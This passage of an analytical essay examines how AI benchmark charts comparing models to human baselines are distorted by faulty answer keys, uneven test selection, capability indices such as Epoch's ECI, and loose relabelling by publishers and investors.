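| MMLU, five subjects | 565 | 31 | 62% | 5.5% |
| ThaiExam | 560 | 26 | 52% | 4.6% |
| MedQA | 998 | 23 | 46% | 2.3% |
| AIR-Bench | 5,693 | 9 | 18% | 0.2% |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | 252 | 6 | 12% | 2.4% |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 261 | 6 | 12% | 2.3% |
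| OpenBookQA | 500 | 2 | 4% | 0.4% |
| MMLU, high school mathematics | 271 | 2 | 4% | 0.7% |

The last column gives minimums, because the experts did not read the remaining questions. Only GSM8K has a fuller count. An earlier team had marked 88 of the 997 questions as invalid, and Truong and colleagues found 16 more, for a total of about 10%. That rate is serious, but it is a quarter of the figure in the AI Index.

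Other summaries also misreport the findings. Stanford AI Lab describes the 88 questions as an error rate of "as high as 5%", although 88 of 997 is 8.8%. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) says the team examined thousands of benchmarks and found as many as one in 20 invalid, but the team examined thousands of questions in nine benchmarks. The article also quotes Truong saying that more than eight in ten flagged questions had flaws. That was true of GSM8K, but across all nine benchmarks 147 of 450 flagged questions had flaws, or about a third.

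Some faults are in the grading rather than in the question or the answer key. Human reviewers found about 30 faults in the first 100 GSM8K questions, 93% of them grading errors. On a question about popsicles, for example, the automatic grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00".

### What wrong keys do to a crossing

Suppose the answer key is wrong on 8% of a test's questions, and that a person knows the correct answer to 90% of the questions and a system to 88%. If neither ever gives the key's wrong answers, the person scores 82.8% and the system 81.0%. The errors lower both scores and slightly narrow the gap. If the system has learned to give half of the key's wrong answers, its score rises to 85.0%, above the human line, even though it knows no more than before.

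Errors in a test's answer key can falsely put an AI system above the human line only if they affect its score and the human score differently. This can happen when a system trains on examples from the same source as the test, as with the BoolQ question about shower gel. It can also happen across tests. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces wrong labels from older datasets into newer benchmarks whose makers copied them unchanged.

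Agreement with wrong answer keys is also a useful sign of contamination, since a model that works out its own answers is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the key. The same audit covered reward models, which score other models' answers during training. One leading reward model agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Contamination could explain this gap, but the model's developers may instead have tuned it too closely to that benchmark.

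A very high score limits how many answers in a test's answer key can be wrong. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists a best score of 95.45% as of September 2026, which is 189 of the test's 198 questions. Unless the model gave the same wrong answer as the key on some questions, at most nine of the key's answers can be wrong.

Recent audits have mostly found faults that lower AI scores. In *From Small to Large* (2026), an AI auditor checked the answer keys of 612 medical questions, and a second reviewer tried to defend each key the auditor rejected. Removing the 125 questions whose keys failed both checks raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed the models' ranking. The audit concentrated on questions that models missed or disagreed about, so some rise was almost certain, and an AI auditor may make the same mistakes as the models being tested.

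*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a much larger effect in physics. Experts reviewed 152 apparent AI errors on three public question sets and traced 148 to the test or its grader, and only four to the models. After the researchers removed flawed questions and repaired the grading, scores rose by an average of 46 percentage points. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

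Tests of software and advanced mathematics also contain faulty questions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, are broken. Epoch AI gives an error rate of 43% for the first version of the main part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch AI combines results from different tests, it rescales the scores from that version so that the highest possible honest score counts as 100%. A raw score of 50% becomes about 88%, because only 57% of the questions were sound.

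With that many faults, a model can be near the highest score a test allows while its curve is still far below the human line. If people took the same faulty test, their score needs the same correction as the model's. Otherwise, the correction alone could move the model above the human line.

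## What many crossings show about general ability

Even if every crossing on the chart were sound, with fair questions, correct answer keys and well-chosen human baselines, the chart would show only that AI had outscored people at labelling photographs, answering questions about short passages and several other tasks. A collection of narrow systems could produce the same chart, so the claim that AI is reaching human-level intelligence needs evidence that the crossings come from some broad ability. Many readers nevertheless draw conclusions about intelligence in general from these tests. The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter article *Science Says AI Isn't as Smart as You (Think)* gives the chart's usual message as AI having "overtaken humans in many cognitive areas", then questions that reading.

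The scores in the 2021 chart came from narrow systems. The systems that passed people on ImageNet could not read, and the ones tested on Switchboard could only transcribe speech. Each curve follows the best score that any system had achieved on one test. A chart full of crossings therefore shows that some system beat people on each test, but it may have been a different system each time. If three models each reached 110% of the human baseline on a different test and 80% on the other two, all three curves would be above the human line, although each model would average only 90%.

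General language models have narrowed this gap but haven't closed it. The AI Index still plots the best model for each test separately. In February 2026, Stanford HAI showed a Google model leading on MMMU and an Anthropic model leading on SWE-bench Verified.

### The museum of everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) compares ImageNet, GLUE and similar tests to a museum in a 1974 Sesame Street storybook. The museum claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, but Grover eventually reaches a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. The paper makes the comparison because researchers present a small collection of examples as a measure of progress in vision or language as a whole.

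Raji and colleagues point out that any benchmark is a finite set of examples from particular places and dates, while general ability would have to cover an open-ended range of tasks. A benchmark might still represent that range if its makers had worked out which skills the ability involves and sampled them systematically. They argue that benchmark makers had not done this, and call the tasks "samples of convenience". A high score is then good evidence of performance on those tasks but poor evidence of anything wider. Raji and colleagues explicitly leave aside the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and criticize the habit of treating a few famous tests as milestones on the way to flexible, general systems.

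The history of the plotted tests supports the charge that they were chosen for convenience. GLUE consists mostly of datasets that already existed. SuperGLUE drew its tasks from other researchers' proposals, keeping those on which people were well ahead of BERT. More than a tenth of ImageNet's categories are dog breeds, a share nobody would choose for a set of categories meant to represent the visible world. The chart's benchmarks were then selected from those already well known. Later tests have the same problem. *Measuring what matters*, the Oxford Internet Institute's review of benchmarks for language models, reports that roughly half of them test abstract qualities such as "reasoning" without a clear, uncontested definition, and that 38% reuse existing benchmarks or exams.

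The objection that the tests are finite would, by itself, also count against every school exam and driving test. We can learn a good deal about a country of 50 million from a poll of 1,000 people if the pollster picks them at random, but not if the pollster asks only friends. So the objection depends mostly on how the tests were chosen. A defender of the chart can answer it by choosing more representative tests, or by showing that scores on different tests are so closely correlated that the choice hardly matters.

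### Gold medals and clock faces

The choice clearly matters for some comparisons. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, Google's Gemini Deep Think earned 35 points and a gold medal within the 4.5-hour time limit. In March 2026, the best model on the clock-reading test ClockBench got 50.6% right, compared with about 90% for people. Stanford HAI uses these two results as its example of "jagged intelligence", meaning very high ability at some tasks and surprising weakness at others.

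Alek Safar, who built ClockBench, drew 180 new clock faces so that they could not have been in any model's training data. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* describes 36 basic designs, with a mix of Roman and Arabic numerals. ClockBench's *Clock Bench* lists four questions for each clock. The model has to read the time or recognise that the hands show an impossible one; add or subtract some time; work out the result of turning a hand; and convert New York time to another time zone. Five people supplied the original human baseline.

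The models made larger errors than people, as well as more of them. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes. The models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours, which suggests that they often mistook one hand for the other or misjudged where a hand pointed. A high general ranking did not ensure accurate clock reading. Claude Opus 4.6 led the Arena ranking, in which users vote on models' answers, in the same month that the ClockBench results gave it a score of 8.9%.

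AI has since advanced in both mathematics and clock reading. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). For clock reading, *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) gives a best score of 66.7% in September 2026, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, up from 13.3% a year earlier. With the human baseline now at 90.7%, AI had closed 69% of the gap in twelve months but still misread a third of the clocks.

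A newer test of stronger models shows a wider gap. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 522 questions about pictures and video clips that people can answer from everyday experience. One asks whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, and another asks why somebody has stopped running after a bus. Twenty people and 25 models answered in their own words.

| Test | People | AI | AI as a share of the human score |
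|---|---|---|---|
| ClockBench, September 2026 | 90.7% | 66.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 74% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense, October 2026 | 93.1% | 53.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | 58% |
| The same | 93.1% | 30.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 32% |

When Guo and colleagues removed the pictures, GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6%, so it had not been guessing from the wording. They also sorted 8,573 failed answers by cause. About 53% came from misperceiving something visible, 41% from a wrong inference about something out of view, and only 5% from faulty logic. This helps explain how AI can be very good at proofs but poor at reading clocks, since proofs are presented as text and most of the failures here happen before any reasoning about the scene can help.

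These tests are not fair samples of human ability either, and a set of tasks that AI does badly represents general ability no better than a set that it does well. ClockBench's maker looked for something easy for people and hard for AI. Guo and colleagues kept only 15% of their 3,466 draft questions and required all reviewers to agree on every answer, which raises the human score.

Weak points can refute some claims that AI is "human-level", though, depending on what the term means. If it means doing at least as well as people at everything people can do, ClockBench alone showed that AI did not meet that standard by September 2026. If it means doing as well on average, someone has to decide which tasks to count and how heavily. A model at 110% of the human baseline on nine tests and 60% on a tenth averages 105%, but if the tenth test gets half the weight, the average drops to 85%.

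Test conditions explain part of the unevenness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a player's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official set-up. Its score rose to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one of which lets the model keep its earlier reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, so the model reached 28% of human performance with the official set-up and 80% with OpenAI's settings.

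Other gaps are harder to attribute to settings. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 479* that language models are very bad at Realtime-Bench, a set of 50 web and game tasks in which a delayed action can cause failure. According to Stanford HAI's 2026 report, robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks. None of the famous curves covers quick reactions or household work.

### The case for a common factor

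Many crossings may be a sign of general ability because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, including benchmarks in different subjects. Psychologists found the same pattern in people more than a century ago, and IQ scores summarise it. If one number for each model can account for most of its results, that number estimates a common factor, and a test can help predict performance on tasks it doesn't contain.

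The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known attempt to estimate such a number for AI. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares it to an IQ test. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who fitted it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, only about a fifth of the possible pairs. The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the calculation, which goes roughly like this:

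1. Put every score on a scale from 0 to 1, with random guessing at 0. Where the share of faulty questions is known, the highest achievable score becomes 1.
2. Take each model's best result on each benchmark, and leave out models with fewer than four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, since scores near either end say little about how able a model is.
3. Give each model one unknown number, its capability C, and each benchmark two, a difficulty D and a slope α.
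4. Predict every score as 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for individual questions in its mathematics index.
5. Search for the values of C, D and α that make the predictions fit all the scores at once, and record the range of values that fit nearly as well.
6. Shift and stretch the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. GPT-5 mini, at 142 on the index, scored 78% on a set of mock competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath. The method attributes that difference to the tests, so it gives FrontierMath a much higher difficulty rating.

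The fifth step also lets Epoch AI compare models that have never taken the same test, as long as other results connect them. Suppose all slopes are 1, and model A scores 50% on one benchmark while model B scores 88%. B is then two units more capable than A. If B scores 50% on a second, harder benchmark that A has never taken, A should score about 12% there.

Scores on two benchmarks can rise at very different speeds while models improve at the same rate, because the benchmarks differ in slope. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has the larger slope. A model needs to gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI. The same gain would take it only from about 37% to 63% on WeirdML, where going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points.

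A single capability score for each model summarizes its benchmark results surprisingly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Ho and colleagues had fitted the capability scores to these same results, which is easier than predicting new ones. The capability score also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. It therefore contained information about performance on long software tasks that most individual benchmarks lacked.

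These figures could also reflect the growth in AI models' size and training over the years. That growth alone would make all their scores rise together, even if the skills had little else in common. Similarly, height and vocabulary rise together among children aged five to fifteen because both grow with age, but this doesn't mean that tall people know more words. A better test is to compare the strengths and weaknesses of models with similar overall ability, which reveals specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on software repair and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

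The common factor is therefore a reasonable answer to part of Raji and colleagues' argument, because results on an arbitrary set of tests help predict results on other tests of the kind AI researchers collect. They are much less useful for predicting performance on clock faces, which are not among the 59 benchmarks.

### Where people land on the same scale

Most readers can't tell what a capability of 150 means. In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to make the scale easier to interpret by adding groups of people to the original paper's data, treating each group as another AI model. It first removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, mostly common-sense tests that are easy for people but have been hard for AI, and took the human scores from published studies.

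| Group | Position on the scale | Human scores behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Average humans | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4%, TriviaQA 79.7% |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4% |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
| Top performers | 4.53 | MATH 90%, GeoBench 90% |

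On this scale, AI passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. GPT-5 scored 2.81, between the levels of a single expert and a committee of experts. The lab forecast that AI would reach the level of top performers by October 2027.

The right-hand column shows how little data the landmarks are based on. The domain experts' position depends on three scores from two tests, GPQA Diamond and MMLU, and one of those scores is an estimate made by MMLU's creators without testing any experts. Passing domain experts on this scale is therefore close to passing them on those two tests, which an ordinary chart already shows. The top performers' mathematics score comes from one three-time Olympiad gold medallist, and AI had passed that score on MATH by the end of 2024. The top performers' position far above GPT-5 probably depends more on their other score,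 which comes from a top player of a geography game. In mathematics, at least, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that a forecast of October 2027 is too late.

When the lab put the eight benchmarks back, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts. Missing data can produce this implausible ranking. In an invented example, a science test has a difficulty of 1 and a picture test, which is much harder for AI, has a difficulty of 3. Both have a slope of 1. Ordinary people take only the picture test and score 95%, which puts their capability at 3 + ln(0.95/0.05), or 5.9. Experts take only the science test and score 80%, which puts theirs at 1 + ln(0.80/0.20), or 2.4. The experts rank lower even though they would do just as well as ordinary people on the picture test, which they never took.

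The lab checked this explanation by guessing some of the missing scores. Most expert groups then moved back above average humans, although average humans still ranked higher than they should. Better data would probably put the human groups in a sensible order.

Under the formula, whoever has the higher capability must have the higher expected score on every benchmark, so better data could not fix the comparison between people and AI. Skilled people working outside their field scored 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while the best models score above 90%. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, people lead by 93.1% to 53.6%. No pair of capability numbers can fit both results. Ho and colleagues acknowledged this limit, writing that a single number "of course" could not cleanly capture capability even for models alone. They used one because it was the simplest thing to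 try.

Leaving out tests that break the pattern is legitimate if the claim is narrowed to match, and the lab did limit its summary to technical and scientific skills. One reader objected that average humans, skilled generalists and experts were all still employable. The lab agreed that matching experts on closed questions under time limits is not the same as replacing them at work.

### What one unit is worth

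The zero point and the size of a unit are both arbitrary on such a scale. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65, so GPT-5 looks 66% more capable. If zero were at a benchmark one unit easier, the figures would be 2.60 and 3.65, and GPT-5 would look 40% more capable. Neither percentage is meaningful, and Epoch AI warns against reading absolute values by themselves. Adding or removing tests can also change a model's capability value. GPT-5's was 2.65 in the paper and 2.81 in the version with human groups.

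Whether equal differences in score represent equal progress depends on the curve chosen for the index. Epoch AI presents the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. On the index's S-shaped curve, with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 95% to 98% each count as one unit. Adding up the area under a bell curve from left to right gives a very similar S-shape, but on that curve the rise from 95% to 98% would be worth about 30% less than the other. Test scores are rarely enough to tell which curve is right, yet the choice affects whether progress seems to speed up or slow down. Epoch AI's evidence of acceleration since 2024 also depends on the scale, though a two- or threefold change in pace is too large for the difference between these curves alone to explain.

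The index's points are easier to interpret when linked to an outside measure. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released the following April, scores 161.3. By that rule, the length of task the best model could complete grew almost fivefold in under nine months. However, the two measures are no longer independent, because Epoch AI now includes METR's time horizons among the index's 59 benchmarks.

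### The early crossings in hindsight

Researchers mostly described the crossings on GLUE in 2019 and SuperGLUE in January 2021 with care. Microsoft made the boldest well-known claim in its DeBERTa announcement, which Raji and colleagues quote. It called the SuperGLUE result a milestone towards general AI, though its researchers added that the model had by no means reached human-level language understanding.

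DeBERTa was a narrow system. Its developers trained it separately for the SuperGLUE tasks, and it could then choose answers to the kinds of question it had been trained on. It could not hold a conversation, write a program or attempt an unfamiliar task from a description. A combination of Google's ALBERT models scored 89.4 on GLUE in 2019, above the human score of 87.1. But when Hendrycks and colleagues tested ALBERT on MMLU a year later, it scored 27.1%, two points better than guessing.

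GPT-3, which led towards today's models, was below the human line at the time. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports a SuperGLUE score of 71.8 for GPT-3, against a human baseline of 89.8. GPT-3 had seen only 32 worked examples of each task and had no further training on them. It could also translate, do some arithmetic and write passable news stories. Ranking the systems of early 2021 by SuperGLUE score would have put the specialised DeBERTa well above the general GPT-3.

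Less than six years later, AI has settled mathematical questions that people had worked on for generations. Besides resolving the Riemann hypothesis, it has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about the difficulty of logic problems on which many results in computer science relied. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Models also work alone for much longer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Long tasks bring their own measurement problems, and METR (2026) warned in June that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended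 heavily on how it analysed the runs.

Someone who looked at the chart in 2021 and expected AI to pass people on harder and more varied tests within a few years was right. Attributing the curves only to faulty tests would have led them to miss this progress. The outcome doesn't refute Raji and colleagues' argument, because they disputed what a score could prove and did not predict that AI would stall.

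The claim that a crossing was evidence of generality is much weaker. Faulty tests and heavy training on each task could produce steep curves even if no general system was coming. Suppose that in 2021 a reader thought there was a 10% chance of broadly capable AI within five years, and thought such curves were 95% likely if it was coming and 70% likely if it was not. Seeing the chart should have raised the reader's estimate only to 13%. GPT-3's mediocre scores on many tasks it had not been trained for deserved more weight than DeBERTa's record on a few tasks it had been trained for.

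A crossing can now be stronger evidence of general ability, because the model has often had no special training for that test and has results on dozens of others. The 2023 version of the chart is better evidence of breadth than the 2021 original because its models were tested with few or no worked examples.

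## How the chart is relabelled, captioned and cited

Most people see a copy of the chart, under a title its makers did not write. Publishers who copy it rarely change the numbers, but they often reword the labels or caption, which can turn a claim about test scores into a claim about what AI can do.

### Tests renamed as abilities

Names like HellaSwag and SuperGLUE mean nothing to most readers. When Our World in Data published its interactive version in April 2024, it replaced each test's name with an ability and explained each choice on the chart's page. The human-comparison chart in Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), the benchmark chapter of the 2026 AI Index, also uses ability labels but adds the test's name in brackets after each one.

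| Test | What the system does | Our World in Data's label | Stanford HAI's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Names handwritten digits | Handwriting recognition | – |
| ImageNet | Chooses a category for a photograph | Image recognition | Image classification |
| GLUE | Completes short language tasks | Language understanding | – |
| SuperGLUE | Completes a harder set of language tasks | Nuanced language interpretation | English language understanding |
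| SQuAD 2.0 | Answers questions about a passage, or recognises that it can't | Reading comprehension with unanswerable questions | Medium-level reading comprehension |
| HellaSwag | Picks the likeliest continuation of a described scene | Predictive reasoning | – |
| MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | General knowledge tests | Multitask language understanding |
| GSM8K | Solves school arithmetic problems | Math problem-solving | – |
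| BIG-Bench Hard | Solves problems on which earlier models did worse than people | Complex reasoning | – |

Some labels stay close to the task. "Image recognition" is fair, and "General knowledge tests" even keeps the word "tests". Others are much broader than the task. MNIST contains only handwritten digits, so a system can master it without being able to read letters. In HellaSwag, the system picks the best of several given endings, but the label "Predictive reasoning" could describe forecasting an election. SuperGLUE includes plain yes-or-no questions about short passages, although "Nuanced language interpretation" suggests irony or tact.

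The two publishers also use similar labels for different tests. "Language understanding" is GLUE on one chart, and "English language understanding" is SuperGLUE on the other. The first chart shows AI overtaking people at understanding language in 2019, and the second shows it in 2021. The mathematics tests differ in difficulty. Our World in Data's "Math problem-solving" is school arithmetic, while Stanford HAI's "Mathematical reasoning" is AIME, an invitation-only competition for strong American high-school students.

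A chart for the public needs plain labels, and an exact description of HellaSwag would not fit at the end of a curve. But adding the test's name in brackets takes only one word and lets a doubtful reader look it up.

Our World in Data kept the words "Test scores" in the chart's title. The description under it is less precise and refers to "the capability of each AI system", although no curve follows a single system. In the credit line, Our World in Data reports only "minor processing" of the original data. That is accurate for the numbers, but the new labels matter more to a reader than most statistical processing would.

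### Old results with a new date

The results on Our World in Data's chart end in 2023. The page was still live in December 2026, with the next update due in January 2027. Its ready-made citation includes the date of the reader's visit, so someone who copies it may print "Retrieved December 3, 2026" under results that are about three years old.

Those results make AI look weaker than it is. When Contextual AI redrew the chart in 2023, it found models still well behind people on only one test, BIG-Bench Hard, which Our World in Data labels "Complex reasoning". A reader who opens the page today could easily conclude that AI still trails people at complex reasoning. Since the data ended, AI has passed the human baselines on MATH, GPQA Diamond and OSWorld, none of which is on the chart.

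The citation is also wrong for half of the curves. It gives the 2021 paper *Dynabench* as the source of the original data, but Contextual AI's post, which the page lists separately, added six of the twelve tests. *Dynabench* has no curve for MMLU or GSM8K.

### A magazine and a report for governments

TIME magazine published a version of the chart in Henshall (2023), *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, under a title claiming that AI was surpassing humans at new tasks at an increasing rate. Taken literally, this means that AI surpasses humans on more tests each year than the year before. Among thirteen well-known tests from MNIST to OSWorld, AI surpassed humans on two in 2015–16, one in 2017–18, three in 2019–20 and two in 2021–22. These counts show no clear increase, and they depend on how many tests a chart maker plots. If the title meant that AI surpasses humans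 on each new test sooner after its release, it was right about the long run since MNIST but not about the years since 2017.

The article also states that AI can "recognize images and speech better than humans". For images, the ImageNet result shows only that models outscored one practised annotator at sorting images into a fixed list of categories.

The caption is overstated, but little of Henshall's argument depends on the chart. The headline's forecast is based on trends in computing power, data and algorithms, and its main source is Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI. The forecast was right, since AI progress did not slow down.

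The chart reached governments in May 2024, when the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI reprinted the series. Kiela and colleagues had argued that tests need replacing once models pass them easily, and that argument did not need an accurate human baseline. But an official judging how capable AI has become needs to know whether the human line represents hurried crowdworkers or specialists.

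### Investors' slides

The bank MUFG redrew Stanford HAI's 2025 chart for a slide in December 2025. MUFG titled its version *Select AI index technical performance benchmarks vs. human performance*. In the caption, MUFG credits Stanford and claims that AI advances "have accelerated in the post-COVID period" and that AI has surpassed human performance "across a wide range of critical benchmarks".

The slide divides the years into 2015–2019 and 2020–2024, so a reader can check the first claim by counting. AI had passed the human baseline on two of the eight tests by 2019 and on seven by 2024, which looks like a sharp acceleration. But four of the eight tests did not exist before 2020, so they could add crossings only to the later period:

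| Tests on the slide | AI passed in 2015–2019 | AI passed in 2020–2024 | Not passed by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four released before 2020 (ImageNet, VQA, SQuAD 2.0, SuperGLUE) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Four released since 2020 (MMLU, MATH, GPQA Diamond, MMMU) | – | 3 | 1 |

The older tests show no sign of a change of pace. There is better evidence that AI progress sped up from 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but it comes from Epoch AI's work on common scales, not from counting how often AI scores crossed the human level.

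The second claim is sound except for the word "critical". Stanford HAI calls its tests "select", and MUFG kept that word in the slide's title. MUFG also kept the word "benchmarks", marked the human line as 100% and gave a dated source.

The slide leaves out the names of the tests. "PhD-level science questions" appears without "GPQA Diamond", so readers can't look up which humans set the baseline. The slide also prints where the curves start, but leaves out the explanation that some of these figures need. "Multitask language understanding", which is MMLU, starts at 36%. A reader may take this to mean that AI began with over a third of human ability, but random guessing would have scored 28% on the same scale.

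BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a slide deck from a venture capital firm, makes a larger claim on less evidence. One slide has a headline saying that AI in 2024 "Surpassed Human Levels of Accuracy & Realism", but the only test shown is MMLU. "Accuracy" is a fair word for the share of multiple-choice questions a model gets right, but MMLU has no connection with "realism".

The slide's small print is much better. BOND names the test, mentions its 57 subjects and gives the human score as 89.8%, which it calls the "generally-accepted" benchmark. Chart makers generally accept this figure, but it is an estimate, not a measured score. AI passed that score in 2023, a year earlier than BOND's headline suggests.

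### Stanford HAI's headline and its caveats

Stanford HAI opens its web page for the 2026 chapter with the finding that AI capability is outpacing its benchmarks and "surpassing human-level performance". The two sentences under this headline describe the rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam and how quickly tests saturate, but neither includes a human score. The best result on Humanity's Last Exam, 38.3%, is evidence that AI is improving fast, but not that it has surpassed humans.

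The headline is based on the chart below it. In a description of the chart for people who cannot see it, Stanford HAI writes more carefully than in the headline that AI exceeds the human baseline "on several benchmarks", while its performance at using computers remains lower. In the full chapter, Stanford HAI adds that the chart covers only tasks that can be "structurally evaluated" and may miss abilities that real use requires. The web page also lists AI's poor results at reading clocks and at household tasks. The whole page gives a fair picture, but these qualifications are lost when someone copies only the headline.

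Copying can also make AI look worse. Stanford HAI reported that AI agents still failed roughly one in three attempts "on structured benchmarks", which fits the top score of 66.3% on OSWorld. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* applies the same figure to "production", meaning real use by businesses, which OSWorld does not measure. Businesses may give agents easier or harder tasks than the test does, and they can check the work before using it, so the real failure rate could be well above or below a third.

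### What "near 100%" meant on SWE-bench Verified

The AI Index's result for SWE-bench Verified shows how much can depend on a few missing words. Each task in the test consists of a program's code and a report of a real fault, collected from the software-sharing site GitHub, and the model has to write a change that repairs it. The top takeaways in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) describe a rise from 60% to near 100% "of meeting the human baseline" in a single year. In its shorter web summary, Stanford HAI left out the last part, so that performance simply rose from 60% to near 100%. The chapter has two more versions:

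| Where the figure appears | Figure | What 100% stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Takeaways in the full report | 60% to near 100% | The human baseline, as stated |
| Web summary | 60% to near 100% | Not stated |
| Chapter, text about the human-comparison chart | About 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025 | The human baseline, but only the surrounding text makes this clear |
| Chapter, section on SWE-bench | 76.8% in February 2026 | Every task solved |

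The rise to near 100% cannot refer to the share of tasks solved, because the best model on the chapter's own leaderboard solved 76.8% of them (384 of 500). The leaderboard includes only models run with the same agent software, and developers' own set-ups can score slightly higher. Elsewhere in the chapter, Stanford HAI credits Claude Sonnet 4.5 with at least 77.2%.

If 76.8% is close to 100% of the human baseline, the baseline is about 77%. It could be as high as 81% if "close to 100%" can mean as little as 95%.

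Neither the chapter's section on SWE-bench nor its appendix gives a human score of 77%, although Stanford HAI marks the human score on the chapter's charts for GPQA Diamond, MMMU and ClockBench. The figure is also hard to explain, because human programmers have already repaired every fault in the test, and their repairs pass its checks. By that standard, people score 100% and the best model was at 77% of human performance.

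METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) uses another human reference. A PR (pull request) is a proposed change to a program. Four maintainers of three projects in the test reviewed 296 changes written by AI. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had adopted all 47. METR therefore reports AI results as a percentage of 68%. A model whose changes the maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50% on this scale.

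Stanford HAI cannot have used METR's 68% as its baseline, because a score of 76.8% would then be 113% of human performance, and the chapter shows models below the human line on SWE-bench Verified. METR's scale has the same form as the AI Index's, but METR states what the baseline is and who set it.

### The 2024 score that does not fit

The 60% for 2024 is even harder to explain. The 2025 AI Index gave 71.7% as the best SWE-bench Verified score of 2024, which OpenAI had announced for o3. With a human baseline of 77%, that is 93% of human performance. AI would then have gained about 7 points on the human-comparison chart in 2025, rather than 40.

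The conflict remains whatever the baseline is. Stanford HAI divided both years' scores by the same human score, so that number cancels out when one position is divided by the other:

score in 2024 / score in 2025 = 60 / 100

With a 2025 score of 76.8%, the 2024 score comes out at 46%. If "about 60%" was really 65% and "close to 100%" was really 95%, it is still only 53%. The possibilities look like this:

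| Human baseline | 2024 score | 2024 position | 2025 score | 2025 position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 71.7% | 93% | 76.8% | 100% |
| 77% | 46% | 60% | 76.8% | 100% |
| 100% | 71.7% | 72% | 76.8% | 77% |
| 119.5% (impossible) | 71.7% | 60% | 76.8% | 64% |

Only a 2024 score of about 46% is consistent with both of Stanford HAI's figures. The score may be this low because the AI Index left out o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 but released the following year. Leaving it out would be defensible but inconsistent, because the same chapter counts o3's GPQA Diamond result as a late-2024 score.

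The scores for the two years may also have come from different set-ups. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records a major upgrade in February 2026 to the software around the models, the test environments and the limits on how much text a model could use. Key models performed significantly better when Epoch AI retested them, and its default graph now shows only results from the new version. Anyone who compares a 2024 score from an old set-up with a 2025 score from a new one will mistake improvements in the set-up for improvements in the AI.

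Stanford HAI puts the data behind its charts in a public folder. The human baseline and the 2024 score used for this curve would be enough to settle the question.

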